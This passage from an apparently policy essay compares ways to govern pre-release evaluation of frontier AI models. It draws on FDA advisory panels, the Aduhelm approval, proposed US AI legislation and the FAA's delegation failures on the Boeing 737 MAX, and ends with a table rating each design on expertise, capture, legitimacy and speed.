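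It is less clear how the evaluators would be paid. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either after a bad report. That is better than renewing a contract for each model, but the companies could still bargain over the next agreement. The design also doesn't name an official who could stop a release. Congress would have to add one, or a company could ignore the findings, even if they were respected.

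### Staff review and an expert panel, as with medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used the fourth design for decades. A drug company runs and pays for clinical trials, then submits the data. FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists check the data and often reanalyse it. In difficult cases, the agency can ask a panel of outside experts for advice. Panels usually include a consumer representative, and an industry representative may attend without a vote.

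FDA staff and the company publish their analyses before the meeting and answer the panel's questions in public. Patients and other members of the public can speak. The panel then votes on questions the FDA wrote, but the agency makes the decision. A company cannot sell a new drug without FDA approval, so the agency can stop a release.

The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory panels. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes on drugs, devices and other medical products. The FDA's action differed from the panel's advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was stricter than the panel.

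*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010-2021* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) looked only at drugs and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of votes. Almost all the new drugs that panels supported won approval, but so did about a third of those that panels opposed. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the FDA is usually the stricter side, but the studies cover different products and decisions, and a drug can win approval long after a first refusal, once the company has supplied more data.

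The best-known disagreement concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven panel members voted that the one favourable trial was not enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer had also objected. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed a protein from the brain, which the agency thought would probably help patients. It had not asked the panel about that argument. Three panel members resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited payment mostly to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer discontinued the drug.

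The panel could not prevent the approval, but anyone could read the evidence and the votes, so doctors and insurers had good reason to doubt the decision. Outsiders had no comparable record when American officials restricted and then released Claude Fable 5.

### Adapting the FDA's method to AI

For a frontier model, staff at the Commerce Department's testing office could run the tests and write the technical report. A panel might include a virologist, a labour economist, a civil-rights lawyer and the head of security at a hospital group. The panel would question the testers and the developer, vote on whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and send its reasons to the official with power over the release. This would give disciplines missing from most testing laboratories a defined role without requiring panel members to run technical tests.

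The Aduhelm case suggests two additions. The panel should be able to add its own questions, since an agency can avoid unwelcome advice by asking about something else. The law should also specify when the agency must call a panel. Daval and colleagues found that the number of FDA drug panels fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An AI agency under pressure to approve a model could decide that it didn't need a panel. The EU's scientific panel has some protection against this, because its members can issue an alert without a request.

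Speed is the main obstacle. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug within ten months of completing a 60-day check of the application, but AI companies release new models every few months. A panel would have to meet several times a year to set pass marks and rules for difficult cases, and leave routine releases to the staff. It could hold urgent meetings if a model crossed a threshold nobody had foreseen.

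Some of the evidence would also be classified. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. An AI panel could work under a similar time limit and hold a closed session for classified evidence and a public one for everything else. Its members would need clearances, which would slow recruitment and might rule out some of the foreign experts and critics a mixed panel most needs.

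### Can technical findings be kept apart from politics?

All four designs assume that people can establish what a model does before someone decides what to do about it. Freedman defended this separation in an article for Transformer, arguing that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. Politicians might still make a bad decision, but they couldn't change the test results to suit it.

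Scholl replied that such insulation is "fanciful". Evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Scholl's deeper objection is that an AI company wants a quick and cheap review, and its customers may too, since much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A verifier that does more than the minimum will lose business to one that doesn't, as happened among the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Scholl adds that punishment can be too small to matter. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud in 2022, its accountants faced a fine of just $745,000.

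Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from choosing the easiest one. Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, because a verifier would get the same amount of work however good its methods were. But a regulator could give more assignments to verifiers with better records, so that they competed for the regulator's approval instead of the companies'. Those records would be hard to measure because no one can yet say reliably which evaluator judged a model correctly.

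Separation can make it easier to see when officials overrule the evidence, even if it can't stop them. The vaccine example shows that politicians and voters can reject a sound finding, but that is different from altering it. Scientists outside government can still publish their results and point out the contradiction. Similarly, if CAISI had published its tests of Claude Fable 5, people could have compared them with the reasons for suspending the model.

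The stronger objection is that many findings already involve value judgments. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether benefits outweigh risks. At the FDA, the specialists who reviewed Aduhelm disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, which depended partly on how much uncertainty patients with few other treatments should accept. Whatever the design, evaluators should therefore report scores, methods and uncertainty separately from their opinion on whether the risk is acceptable. A public body can then reject that opinion without disputing the measurements.

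### What went wrong at Boeing

Amodei chose aviation as a model for AI regulation, but it is also a cautionary example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some safety checks on its behalf. This lets a small agency draw on the engineers who know the aircraft best. For Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

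The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing expanded the software's power during development and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the expansion, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials.

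Pressure on the employees who did the delegated work was part of the problem. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House transportation committee staff report, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve the people who do such work and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

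An outside verifier would be more independent than a Boeing engineer, because the company under review wouldn't be its employer. But independence would not have fixed the other failure, that important information about a change never reached the people who needed it. AI models change more often than aircraft, and a company may give a model new tools or more autonomy between reviews. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access "upon request", so a verifier that hadn't heard of a change might not know what to ask for. The law could instead require companies to tell the verifier and the government about every significant change before it takes effect.

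The FAA also had the legal power to refuse certification, but it had delegated much of the work it needed to decide when to use that power. An AI agency that relied on private verifiers could have the same problem. It would need enough technical staff to repeat some of the tests and notice what a report had left out. Its own staff should also review the newest and least understood risks, because a verifier's assumptions about these are most likely to be wrong.

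### How the designs compare

In the table, "licensed verification" refers to the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. The judgements about AI are forecasts, because no country has yet used any of these designs for frontier models.

| Design | Expertise | Capture | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Strong on testing; weak on weighing benefits against risks | High risk from companies, which choose the verifier; some political risk through licensing | Moderate: Congress sets the standard and reports are partly public, but verifiers make value judgements | Slow to start; afterwards reports at least every six months, with no wait before release |
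| Industry-funded standards body | Strong on hacking, biology and deception; little on social effects | No shopping for reviewers, but the whole industry pays | Weak abroad and among people worried about jobs or rights | Up to 30 days before release |
| Separate standards, tools and evaluation | Broadest, if the evaluators can work together | Lowest risk from companies in setting standards; some risk through tools and funding | Strong on paper, with seats for allies and public interest groups | Slow to build, because several institutions must agree |
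| Staff review and expert panel | Strong if the agency can recruit testers; the panel adds other fields | Less exposed to company money; more exposed to political pressure | Strongest if hearings, votes and reasons are public | Slowest for each model, unless the panel handles only standards and hard cases |
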